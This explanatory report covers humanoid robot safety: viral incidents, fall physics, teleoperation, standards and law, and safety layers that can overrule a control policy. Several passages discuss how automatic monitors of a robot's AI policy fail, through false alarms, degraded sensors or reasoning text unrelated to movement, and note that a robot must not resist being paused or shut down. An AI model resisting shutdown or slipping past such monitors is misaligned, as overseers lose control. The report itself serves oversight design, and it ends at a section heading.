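Figure's humanoid, Figure 02, spent ten months in 2025 at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, fetching sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW's account of the pilot describes additional safety barriers and partitions. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint describes Agility Robotics' two-legged robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Yicai Global's *DQ Deploys Robot at 24-Hour Shop on Shanghai's Nanjing West Road* (2026) reports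 that a wheeled humanoid at a Dairy Queen makes ice cream autonomously in its own workspace, taking about twice as long per order as an employee.

These sites show that humanoids can do repetitive work, but they provide little evidence of whether people can read or manage the robots, because the barriers reduce the need to do so.

People get much closer at public events. Over the National Day holiday in October 2026, robots poured tea, played table tennis and answered children's questions at a theme park in South China, according to China Daily's *Robots wow travelers over weeklong holiday* (2026). Humanoids at such events often perform preprogrammed dances or martial arts. They may not need an operator during the show, but they might not change a move when somebody gets in the way.

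Homes are the newest setting. 1X (2026), which makes the home robot NEO, announced in April that its California factory had started full production. The first robots went to its laboratory and to internal home testing, and customer deliveries were planned for later in the year. The company says it sold its first year's capacity of more than 10,000 robots in five days, but SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the product, says these were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit. Figure has tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. By Figure's own count, they completed the whole chore in 56% of trials, so an owner who expected the robot to finish would have been wrong almost half the time.

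### The dance in Cupertino

In March 2026, a video spread showing a humanoid dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot began its routine near diners, then pounded a table and sent chopsticks and condiments flying. Jacobs' *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* reports that one employee held on to the robot while apparently searching her phone for the controls. Two colleagues joined her, and they pulled it away from the tables by a strap at its neck while its arms and legs kept moving. The robot continued for about another minute. Nobody was injured.

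Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned or was out of control. According to HotNews' *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*, the company said that the movements were preprogrammed and that staff had brought the robot closer to the table than usual because a guest asked. This is plausible, and it makes the incident more worrying, because it would mean that the robot normally keeps dancing after it hits a table.

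An employee who knew the routine could have predicted where the robot's arms would go, but the diners probably couldn't. Treating the robot as a rational agent would have misled them. A human dancer who hit a table would stop, so a diner might reasonably have expected the robot to stop too.

The staff knew something was wrong and were close enough to touch the robot, but couldn't stop it quickly. Joanna Stern, a technology analyst at NBC News, said that such a robot should have an emergency stop, though the employees didn't seem to know how to use it. Participants in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment had similar difficulty, and about half failed to switch off a small robot at the first attempt. It remains unclear whether the Cupertino robot had a stop button, whether the app sent a command that the robot ignored, or whether the dance simply ended.

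### The kick in Xinjiang

In June 2026, news spread that a Unitree G1 in a clown wig had kicked a young boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Xinjiang, China. Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί στο στομάχι κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης πολεμικών τεχνών* places the show in Urumqi's botanical garden and reports that the robot took up a fighting stance before it spun and kicked. The boy had leaned in close, according to Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026). He doubled over in pain, while the robot stumbled, regained its balance and continued the show. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the boy escaped serious injury, but that his mother complained staff were slow to react.

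An adult might have recognised from the robot's fighting stance that a kick was coming, but not which way the robot would turn or how far its leg would reach. Nobody should expect a kindergarten child to work this out. The kick was probably too fast for an operator to stop, because people need about a second to react. Somebody had to intervene earlier, by keeping the crowd behind a line or pausing the show when the boy crossed it.

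*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, the routine apparently had no effective rule for cancelling a kick when a person was within reach. It is unknown whether the robot's sensors detected the boy, how far back the organisers had told people to stand, or whether anyone tried to stop the robot.

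The severity is also uncertain. Lim gives the force of a G1's kick as about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. But 100 newtons is roughly what such an object weighs at rest, and an impact depends on speed and on how quickly the foot stops. If two kilograms of foot and shin moving at 4 metres per second came to rest within 5 centimetres, the average force would be:

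force = mass × speed² / (2 × stopping distance) = 2 × 16 / 0.1 = 320 newtons

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why one figure for kicking force can't settle how dangerous the robot was.

Lim also describes a G1 that injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, a robot tripped, fell and then kicked while performers backed away. NDTV attributes the fall to the robot "getting confused" by too many people. The robot's behavior might have looked much the same if it had simply continued its programmed sequence after falling.

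### The remote control in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026, an engineer in Shaoxing, in eastern China, started a humanoid's program and stood beside it holding the remote. Within seconds, the robot moved towards him and kicked the remote out of his hand. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) reports that he dodged another movement, picked up the remote and moved away. The robot finished with a gesture like a martial arts bow.

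The robot surprised the engineer, even though he was better placed to predict it than any member of the public would have been. If the remote was the only way to stop the robot, nobody could stop it while the remote was out of his hands. The reports don't include how long he was without the remote.

The cause is disputed. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) says that the developers blamed a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. RT is a Russian state outlet, so its account needs confirmation. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* says that the developers had not publicly given a cause. The robot's bow suggests that it may instead have been performing a martial arts routine while the engineer was standing in the wrong place.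 As adn Noticias points out, the footage doesn't show that the robot had formed its own intention to attack him.

A control that stops the robot when the operator lets go might have helped in Shaoxing. But the designer would have to decide what a two-legged robot should do when it stops.

### Why cutting the power isn't a safe stop

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections. If it loses power, "it can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Many industrial arms, by contrast, have brakes that hold their joints in place when the power goes off.

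A simple calculation shows how little time a person would have. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform rod 1.7 metres tall that pivots at its feet. If it starts from a lean of five degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. The speed of the top end as it lands is approximately:

speed = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) = 7.1 metres per second

A person who took one second to react would have 0.2 seconds left to get out of the way. A real robot's knees and hips would probably bend, which could make the fall quicker and its direction harder to predict.

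The energy of the fall also depends on weight. An 80-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 706 joules if it falls flat. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at the same height releases about 265 joules. A fall can create other hazards too. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, a Chinese robot training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks.

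Makers have different answers to this problem:

| Approach | How it reduces the danger | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled collapse (Neura's 4NE1) | The robot tries to recover its balance, then folds down on itself | It may land on someone at its feet, or lack the working joints it needs to fold |
| Avoiding, stopping or kneeling (Agility's Digit 5) | The robot responds to people before anything has failed | It may not detect someone, or may be carrying a load when it has to kneel |
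| Low weight and padding (1X's NEO) | A fall or collision carries less energy | It can still hurt a frail person or spill what it is holding |
| Wheeled base (Dexmate) | The battery and electronics sit low, so the robot is much harder to tip | It can't climb ordinary stairs, and its arms can still hit someone |
| Barriers | People stay out of reach | Somebody has to enter for repairs, and a home has no room for a cage |

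As a last resort, Neura's robot is designed to fold up and collapse, which the company's founder, David Reger, compares to a building imploding. If this works, it should protect someone standing a metre away, whom a rigid fall could hit. But Reger's example of what might trigger the collapse is a faulty knee, which could also affect how the robot folds. His description is a claim about the design, not evidence of how often the collapse works.

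Agility's Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to a company statement quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass, so a later loss of power should do less harm. It also signals to people that the robot has detected someone.

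Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the robot's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects. A robot that stays standing is harder to read, because a worker who sees it stand still may not know whether it has stopped for her or hasn't noticed her. Someone who took seriously Tangermann's joke about a robot flinching in fear might also expect the robot to avoid hurting her in situations its safety rules don't cover.

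NEO weighs 30 kilograms (66 pounds) and has a soft body with covered joints. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a score below 250 on HIC, a measure of head injury risk developed from car crash research, but doesn't specify the collision behind that score. The page also lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second, at which a hand would cross 40 centimetres in 0.05 seconds. Reviewers describe NEO as slow, so software probably keeps it well below that speed in normal use. Its safety therefore depends on those software limits as well as on its padding.

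A wheeled base seems simplest for a factory with level floors, but robots in homes with stairs may need legs. Until a standard now in preparation provides common tests, buyers will have to rely heavily on makers' own claims about falls.

### When a distant person is in control

NEO's owner may also have to work out who is controlling it. 1X says the robot works autonomously by default. For chores it hasn't learned, the owner can schedule an "Expert", a company employee who guides the robot remotely. She can also pilot it herself from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset.

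When the Wall Street Journal's reporter tried NEO in October 2025, a person wearing a headset controlled everything it did. NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled while closing a dishwasher, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). 1X disclosed the operator and presents remote help as part of the product, so this evidence doesn't support Daring Fireball's conclusion that the product looked like a scam. But "autonomous by default" describes only the robot's normal mode and doesn't specify how much housework it can finish alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that a task lasting more than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. 1X could settle the question by publishing the share of chores that NEO completes in customers' homes without an operator.

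During an Expert session, the intention to pick up a cup belongs to the operator, even if the robot's software keeps the body balanced. The owner can reasonably predict what the robot will do from the operator's beliefs and wishes, because a person really has them. The operator can also understand "I'm still drinking that" without a planner. The operator sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, but 1X promises to blur people in the picture. Blurring protects their privacy but might also hide a shake of the head or a glance at the cup.

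According to SMARTmania, the owner schedules these sessions, admits the operator by voice or phone, and can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. The light rings on NEO's head change colour while the operator is connected. An owner who knows the code can tell that a person is in control, but a guest may not. Schreiter and colleagues found that people often misread unfamiliar light signals, so the robot should probably announce the start and end of a session aloud as well. The household also needs to know when the person in control is a relative using the app.

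The distinction still matters after the operator disconnects, because 1X uses the sessions to train NEO. 1X says its networks for an earlier version learned to predict teleoperated actions directly from sensor data. NEO might therefore reach for a cup one week because an operator chose it, and make almost the same movement the next week because a policy imitates operators. The two reaches could look identical to the owner, but saying "not that one" might work only in the first case.

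According to SMARTmania, remote operators controlled part of what Tesla's Optimus humanoids did as they served drinks and talked with guests at an October 2024 event, and Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. A guest who thought the software was doing everything could have badly misjudged what the next Optimus would be able to do.

1X expects operators to become less necessary. Its World Model generates a short video of how a task should look, then converts the video into movements. The model takes 12 seconds to compute five seconds of movement. This delay makes the robot slow, but the owner might have time to object if the app showed her the video before the robot moved.

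### What the incidents can't tell us

The robots in Cupertino, Xinjiang and Shaoxing were all performing or demonstrating movements, and all three incidents are known mainly from viral video. They don't show that performances are more dangerous than factory work, because there may be no public video of a robot pinching somebody's hand in a warehouse, and thousands of uneventful dances don't make the news. Articles that repeat the same footage and company statement add little independent evidence.

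Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one whom the robots had seriously hurt or killed. This is somewhat reassuring, but makers may not hear about every injury, and "seriously" excludes the boy in Xinjiang. The fleets have also been small. If injuries occur independently at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is exp(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so *n* hours without an injury rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*.

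Even if nobody was hurt in the BMW pilot's 1,250 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 417 hours. Ruling out a rate of one per 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 injury-free hours, or 240 pilots of that length. A rate of one per 100,000 hours would matter at the scale 1X has planned, because if 10,000 NEOs each worked one hour a day, there would be about 37 injuries a year. Hours worked behind barriers are also poor evidence that a robot is safe beside children.

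Makers of self-driving cars have spent over a decade building systems to collect and learn from failures. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services, estimates that humanoid makers are about ten years behind (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit would benefit if makers agreed, but the published record of these incidents supports his general point.

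A useful incident record would contain at least the following:

| Entry | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Robot model, software version and mode: fixed routine, learned policy or remote operator | Whose or what intention governed the movement? |
| Commands sent to the joints and positions measured | Did the program order the kick in Shaoxing, or did the robot depart from its program? |
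| Sensor data and detections, with times | Did the software detect the boy in Xinjiang before the kick? |
| Signals given, and where everyone stood | Could a bystander have predicted the movement in time? |
| When someone tried to stop the robot, when it received the command, and when it stopped | Did the app in Cupertino fail, or did the employee not find the control? |
| The robot's load, how it stopped, and any injury or damage | Did the stop itself cause harm? |
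| Hours worked near people, including hours without incident | How often does this happen? |

The robot's log and the video would need to use the same clock, or investigators would have to align them. The record should also cover near misses, such as a robot stopping just short of a child, because they are probably more common than injuries and could reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

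## What designers, standards and law require

An owner can't add a stop that works mid-step to her humanoid, or a log of what it was trying to do, so the maker has to build them in. Whether the maker is required to do so depends on standards, which are mostly voluntary, and on laws written largely for other machines. Both cover stopping a robot in far more detail than showing what it intends. Research has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on standards or on social and ethical questions.

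### Standards for robots that can fall

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to keep balancing. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's report on a talk by Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. The industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so ISO defined the category as robots that can fall over when their power fails.

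This scope is sensible for dealing with falls, the new hazard that Franklin describes, but it ignores appearance. The standard will cover a robot dog but apparently not a humanoid upper body on a stable wheeled base, although a guest would probably assume the humanoid understands more. The text isn't final, so it could still include requirements for signals or logs.

Until then, the main standard for factories is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. It requires both a protective stop, which sensors can trigger, and an emergency stop, which a person triggers. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once, category 1 brings it to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so category 2 doesn't qualify, although it would let a humanoid stay on its feet. In a category 1 stop, a standing humanoid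 would have to sit or kneel before the power was cut.

ISO 10218 also prohibits anyone else from starting a movement from another panel while somebody is guiding the robot with a hand-held control. But the standard excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so it doesn't cover a robot clearing a table at home.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, fits a home better. It covers hazards from wrong autonomous decisions and from people failing to notice the robot, such as when a quiet machine comes up behind someone. The second hazard concerns the robot's presence, not what it is about to do.

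IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to covering how people read a robot's intentions. It defines levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At level 3, a user can ask why the system did what it just did. At level 4, she can ask what it would do in a given situation, such as "What would you do if the cup were full?" This is nearly the test of reading used in this report. A correct answer would tell her what she needs to know, but a fluent answer may be unrelated to the policy that moves the arm, so an assessor would have to put a full cup on the table and see whether the robot did what it had said. The standard lets makers and their customers choose which level a product should reach.

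| Standard | Covers | Showing intention | Stopping | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 (in preparation) | Industrial robots that must balance | Undecided | Must deal with falls after a loss of power | Undecided |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | No notice of the next goal | Emergency and protective stops | No log of goals |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | People must be able to notice the robot | Emergency and protective stops | No log of goals |
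| IEEE 7001 | Any autonomous system | Explanations on request at higher levels | Not its subject | A recorder for investigators at higher levels |

Another new international standard sets out tests of how well legged robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, as iXBT reported in September 2026. A robot could pass such tests without showing people where it was going.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, contains the most direct legal requirement for a readable robot. Its ergonomics section covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. Where relevant, the maker must design such a machine to communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand.

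The duty is owed to operators, meaning people who run, clean, maintain or move the machine. An owner would count as an operator when she gives the robot a command, but her dinner guest would not. The requirement to communicate "why" is also hard to meet, because there may be no explanation of a VLA's action that is both short and true. A maker could satisfy an inexperienced inspector with a fluent explanation, so it would be better to check whether the robot does what it announced.

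The regulation also bars such machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, and requires that people can correct them at all times to keep them safe. The task limit works well for a welding robot, but it would not stop a humanoid assigned to housework from pouring away a full cup of coffee, because that falls within its task.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a home humanoid. Many control policies stop learning before the robot is sold, so their behaviour may not count as self-evolving. The regulation also excludes household appliances that EU electrical or radio law already covers, and a maker might argue that a robot sold for housework is one of them.

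The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess a product and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. Machinery requires outside assessment when self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function. A humanoid that uses a neural network to detect people and halt its arm would therefore probably be high-risk. A humanoid that used a laser scanner with fixed rules for this function might not be, even if a vision-language-action model chose which objects the robot picked up.

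A humanoid can also be high-risk if people use it for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as managing workers or recognising emotions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring people's intentions from biometric data, which can include data about their behaviour. A robot that works out from its owner's gaze which cup she means could therefore be high-risk. A robot would not be high-risk merely because nobody can read its own intentions.

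Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For a humanoid, a safe state can only mean a posture in which it won't fall or drop what it is holding. Article 12 requires the system to keep logs automatically.

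Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its *deployer* to interpret what it does. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. If a cleaning company sent a humanoid to the owner's home, the company would be a deployer, and the maker would have to give it the information needed to interpret what the robot does. If the owner bought the same robot herself, she would not be a deployer, but the maker would still have to build in the stop.

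The EU postponed these duties in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less settled how the duties will apply to a humanoid that counts as machinery. Legislators wanted to spare machinery makers two overlapping sets of rules, so some duties may come through later acts under the Machinery Regulation instead of directly through the AI Act.

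### China and the United States

In early 2026, a technical committee under China's industry ministry published a standards framework specifically for humanoids, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. Xinhua later reported that a draft guide from August calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including rules for giving each robot a unique identifier.

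The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers testing in simulation, according to a state television report carried by Sina. E Lei, who handles standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the part on motion control, explained the figures to Beijing Daily:

| Subject | Figure in the standards |
|---|---|
| Suggested top speed when approaching people | 0.5 metres per second |
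| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 per second |
| Time to compute a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success |
| Extracting and combining information for decisions | At least 95% accuracy |

The newspaper calls the speed a red line, but also describes it as a suggestion. East Money lists the motion-control part as GB/T 48317.4, and the T marks a recommended standard. The suggested speed matches the hand's speed in the earlier calculation, in which a person couldn't stop a reach without advance warning.

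None of these figures measures whether a person can predict the robot. The 20-millisecond limit helps the robot stay upright, but saves little time for someone who takes a second to react. A robot that drops 15% of the fragile objects it picks up would meet the standard for grasping, but an owner who always expected it to succeed would be wrong about one time in seven.

Mandatory rules may follow. In December 2026, the ministry sought comments on nine proposed mandatory standards, on subjects including electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design, according to ITHome. 72News, a Russian outlet, reports that drafters will have 18 months for each, so the drafts would be due in about the middle of 2028 if work starts promptly.

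According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), the proposed standard would require a robot to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand and could turn off the robot's "emotional mode" with one touch. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier, and the standard would divide responsibilities among developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers.

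The emotional switch does control behaviour and would be easy to test. The identity rule could mislead people when a remote operator is in control. A humanoid might keep telling a guest that it is a robot without disclosing the most important fact, that a company employee is looking through its cameras.

The United States appears to have no federal safety rule specifically for humanoids. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous household products. American industry has adopted ISO 10218 as a voluntary national standard. Franklin points out that customers and regulators can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice by asking for certification. However, this gives little protection to someone who buys a robot from a maker that never sought certification.

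| Date | What takes effect or is due |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | EU Machinery Regulation |
| 1 April 2027 | China's first six national standards |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the uses in Annex III |
| About May 2028 | ISO 25785-1 |
| About mid-2028 | China's nine mandatory standards, if drafting starts promptly |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in regulated products |

Manufacturers won't wait for these dates. According to Global Times, China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an official expected over 100,000 for the full year. At that rate, manufacturers would build another 150,000 before the mandatory standards were ready.

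### A layer that can overrule the policy

Engineers can't prove that a large neural network will never make a robot swing an arm into somebody. Many therefore want a separate, simpler layer that checks each movement and can stop it. Liu and colleagues divide the design of humanoids into physical, cognitive, social and ethical questions, and place such guardrails under the cognitive ones. In their framework, the low-level controller should limit force and collision energy, the layer above it should contain social and ethical rules, and the planner should assess risk.

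As the risk rises, they want the robot to become slower, less stiff and less autonomous, and to make its intentions more obvious through its gaze, exaggerated movements and clear signals. If that isn't enough, it should make a protective stop, hand over to a person or switch to a more limited mode. People must always be able to pause it or shut it down, and it must not resist. Most of this is feasible, although a walking robot can't exaggerate its movements much without losing balance.

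Liu and colleagues also want the guardrails to learn and adapt to users and surroundings. This is hard to reconcile with inspection, because testing a limit provides no evidence about the limit the robot later learns. A workable compromise would be to let the robot learn to be more cautious with a frail person, but never let it loosen its fixed limits.

Separating people from a moving robot takes a surprising amount of space. The method in ISO 10218 calculates how far away a person must be when the robot starts to stop:

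distance = person's speed × (detection time + stopping time) + robot's speed × detection time + robot's travel while stopping + allowances for error

The usual assumption is that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and detects people in 0.1 seconds. If it stops in 0.2 seconds, like the arm in the earlier example, the distance is 0.48 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.58 metres before the allowances. If it is in mid-step and needs 0.7 seconds, the distance is 1.28 + 0.05 + 0.18 = 1.51 metres. In a small kitchen, a humanoid that kept this distance would get little work done. The standard's alternative is to limit force so that contact doesn't injure anyone, which suits a light, padded robot better than a 90-kilogram one.

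NVIDIA sells a system called Halos for building such a layer. NVIDIA says the computer has a separate safety processor with its own power supply, clock and connections, so a crash in the AI software shouldn't disable the safety functions. Cameras around a workplace can also add to what the robot sees. Agility is building Halos into the software its Digit humanoid uses to detect people. These are a vendor's claims, and NVIDIA's note on using Halos for safety is available only under a confidentiality agreement.

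NVIDIA describes the processor as capable of "SIL 3". Under the underlying standard, a function at this level that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. For a fleet of 10,000 humanoids each working one hour a day, that would allow at most one failure every two to three years. This limit covers faults in the safety function, not a neural network's failure to recognise a child under a table. If each robot met a person ten times a day and the network missed one person in every 100,000 encounters, the fleet would miss 365 people a year. Buyers need both the failure rate and the miss rate, and the miss rate is much harder to establish.

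There is also disagreement about how separate the layers should be. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, NVIDIA's Amit Goel says that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This would let the robot keep working in some situations where a simple monitor would halt it. But if the safety layer relies on the policy's interpretation of the scene, one error in that interpretation can affect both. The safety layer should be able to use the policy's interpretation to restrict the robot further, but should require independent evidence before it loosens a restriction.

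The layer should also run on the robot. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of connected humanoids, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note that planning and learning can tolerate the delay of using a nearby server, while balance needs fast local control. A humanoid can fall because a single control update arrives late. Wall cameras could warn the robot about somebody behind a door, but it must still be able to stop safely when the wireless connection fails.

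### Six requirements and how to test them

A robot can also do something harmless that nobody authorised. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that withdrawing a robot's authority is different from responding to a fault or hazard, and that stopping halfway through an action can create risks of its own. Designers of industrial robots should therefore define approved ways to end each task early. If the owner says "leave the cup" when the robot has already lifted it, the robot would do better to put it back on the table than to freeze with it over her laptop.

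The table lists six requirements based on this idea and the earlier experiments. Some come from existing rules, while others are proposals that no rule discussed above fully covers.

| Requirement | Source | Who uses it | How to test compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of action | Machinery Regulation, for operators; extended here to bystanders | Lay user, bystander | Show people the notice, ask what the robot will do, and compare their answers with what it does, including after someone moves the objects |
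| Display of who is in control | Proposed here; China's identity rule comes close | Lay user, bystander | Switch at random between policy, family member and remote operator, and ask untrained guests who is in control |
| Confirmation of corrections | Override duty in Article 14; the confirmation step comes from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* | Lay user, remote operator | Secretly block some corrections and check that the robot doesn't confirm them |
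| A stop ending in a stable posture | Article 14's "safe state"; Liu and colleagues on protective stops | Everyone nearby | Press stop at random moments while the robot walks, bends and carries a load; record time, travel, falls and spills |
| A log of goals and commands | Article 12 and the Machinery Regulation for parts of it; Gill-Lakhowal for records of authority | Engineer, inspector | Stage an incident and ask investigators to reconstruct it from the log alone |
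| Ranked authority | Gill-Lakhowal on withdrawn authority; ISO 10218 on single control | Lay user, remote operator | Have people give conflicting orders, then withdraw one person's authority in mid-task |

Showing who controls the robot is the easiest requirement to meet, because the software already detects whether an operator has connected. The rules for ranked authority can be short, but the robot must also identify who is speaking, and in a noisy kitchen it will sometimes mistake a guest for the owner. Such mistakes matter less under the rule suggested earlier, that anyone may stop the robot but only the owner may restart it.

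A robot can easily announce its next step, but making the announcement reliable is hard because the policy may not follow the planner. A designer could have the safety layer stop the arm if the hand heads for anything other than the announced object. The robot could also pause after announcing a risky step. By the earlier calculation, two seconds would give most people time to say "not the cup", if the arm stopped as soon as they finished speaking.

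A robot can confirm a correction to its position or force by measuring the result. A lasting instruction such as "never take a cup that has something in it" is harder to confirm, because a single success is not enough.

A stop in a stable posture is the hardest of the six for a robot with legs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 100 ends in a fall, an inspector needs 299 successes in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. She needs another 299 for each situation she wants to judge separately, such as walking downstairs or carrying a pot. Gill-Lakhowal's advice to withdraw authority at random points matters here because a maker who chose the moments would naturally choose ones when both feet were on the floor.

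A robot could store weeks of movement logs, overwriting the oldest data. For a robot with 30 joints, recording a command and a measured position for each joint 1,000 times a second, at four bytes each, takes 240,000 bytes a second, or about 0.86 gigabytes an hour. Recording goals is harder. If the planner passes on vectors instead of sentences, the log can hold the vectors and the exact software version so that engineers can rerun them, but an investigator couldn't read the goal directly.

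Keeping logs also conflicts with privacy. China's proposed ethics standard would require companies to delete data within set periods, while the EU's Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on certain safety decisions for a year. One answer is to store the commands sent to the robot's joints and the positions of people it detects for longer, and to keep video only from around the time of stops, collisions and near misses.

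### What a body adds to oversight

Much of the language in Article 14 suits software that makes recommendations to a person. A bank employee can leave a loan application overnight before rejecting the software's recommendation. When a humanoid reaches for a cup, its owner has about a second to intervene, and a humanoid in mid-step can't simply wait for approval.

The power to reverse a decision is also less useful with a robot. The bank can reconsider the loan, but nobody can recover spilled coffee or undo a child's injury. More of the oversight therefore has to happen before the robot acts, by limiting what it may do without asking. The limit should depend on how easily someone could undo the result. The robot can move a plate without permission, but perhaps it should ask before emptying a cup, throwing away a letter or turning on the stove.

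Humanoid robots also differ from chatbots in how they affect bystanders. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can usually close it, but a guest at dinner or a child at a street show may never have agreed to be near the robot and hasn't read its instructions. No rule should rely on bystanders understanding the robot's lights. Nguyen and colleagues define success in this area as people being able to anticipate, rely on and override a fleet of humanoids. That is a good goal for trained staff, but the robot also needs to be safe around bystanders who do none of these things.

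No person can check commands that change hundreds of times a second, so an automatic monitor has to do part of the oversight, and somebody has to check that monitor. Suppose one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also stops 1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 movements, it will stop the robot about 101 times, and only about one of those stops will be necessary. If the robot makes a movement every five seconds, it will stop needlessly about every eight minutes. Staff may well turn the monitor off, and they would then have less protection than a cruder monitor would give them if they left it on.

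A monitor's sensors can also fail without the monitor detecting it. Liu and colleagues describe a US investigation into four crashes in which Tesla cars, with the company's driving software engaged, met glare, fog or dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. They think the software's core failure was continuing with high confidence after the camera images had degraded. They recommend that robots measure the quality of their own sensing and have a second kind of sensor to fall back on. An inspector can test this by covering a camera, pointing a lamp at it or replaying an old image. Monitors that read a policy's written reasoning need a different check, because the text may not determine how the robot moves.

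Nguyen and colleagues warn that connected humanoids could spread unsafe knowledge through a fleet. If one household taught its robot to clear away half-full cups, an update could make thousands of other robots do the same overnight. Makers should rerun the safety tests on every new version, and should not share what a robot learns in one home with other robots until someone has examined it.

Oversight has to match what people can do in the time they have. The owner knows what she wants and can interrupt within seconds, but she should not be responsible for noticing a fault in the policy. A remote operator can take over a difficult task or hold the robot still for a minute while somebody decides what to do. The developer has to make the planned goal visible, set the fixed limits and correct faults that appear in many homes. Inspectors can test the stop, the monitor and the log before sale,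 and investigate accidents without relying on the maker's explanation.

China's proposed division of duties covers the companies and the regulator but, at least as reported, not the person at home. This is reasonable if it means she has no duty to supervise the robot, but she still needs the right to overrule it.

### Whether a safety layer is enough

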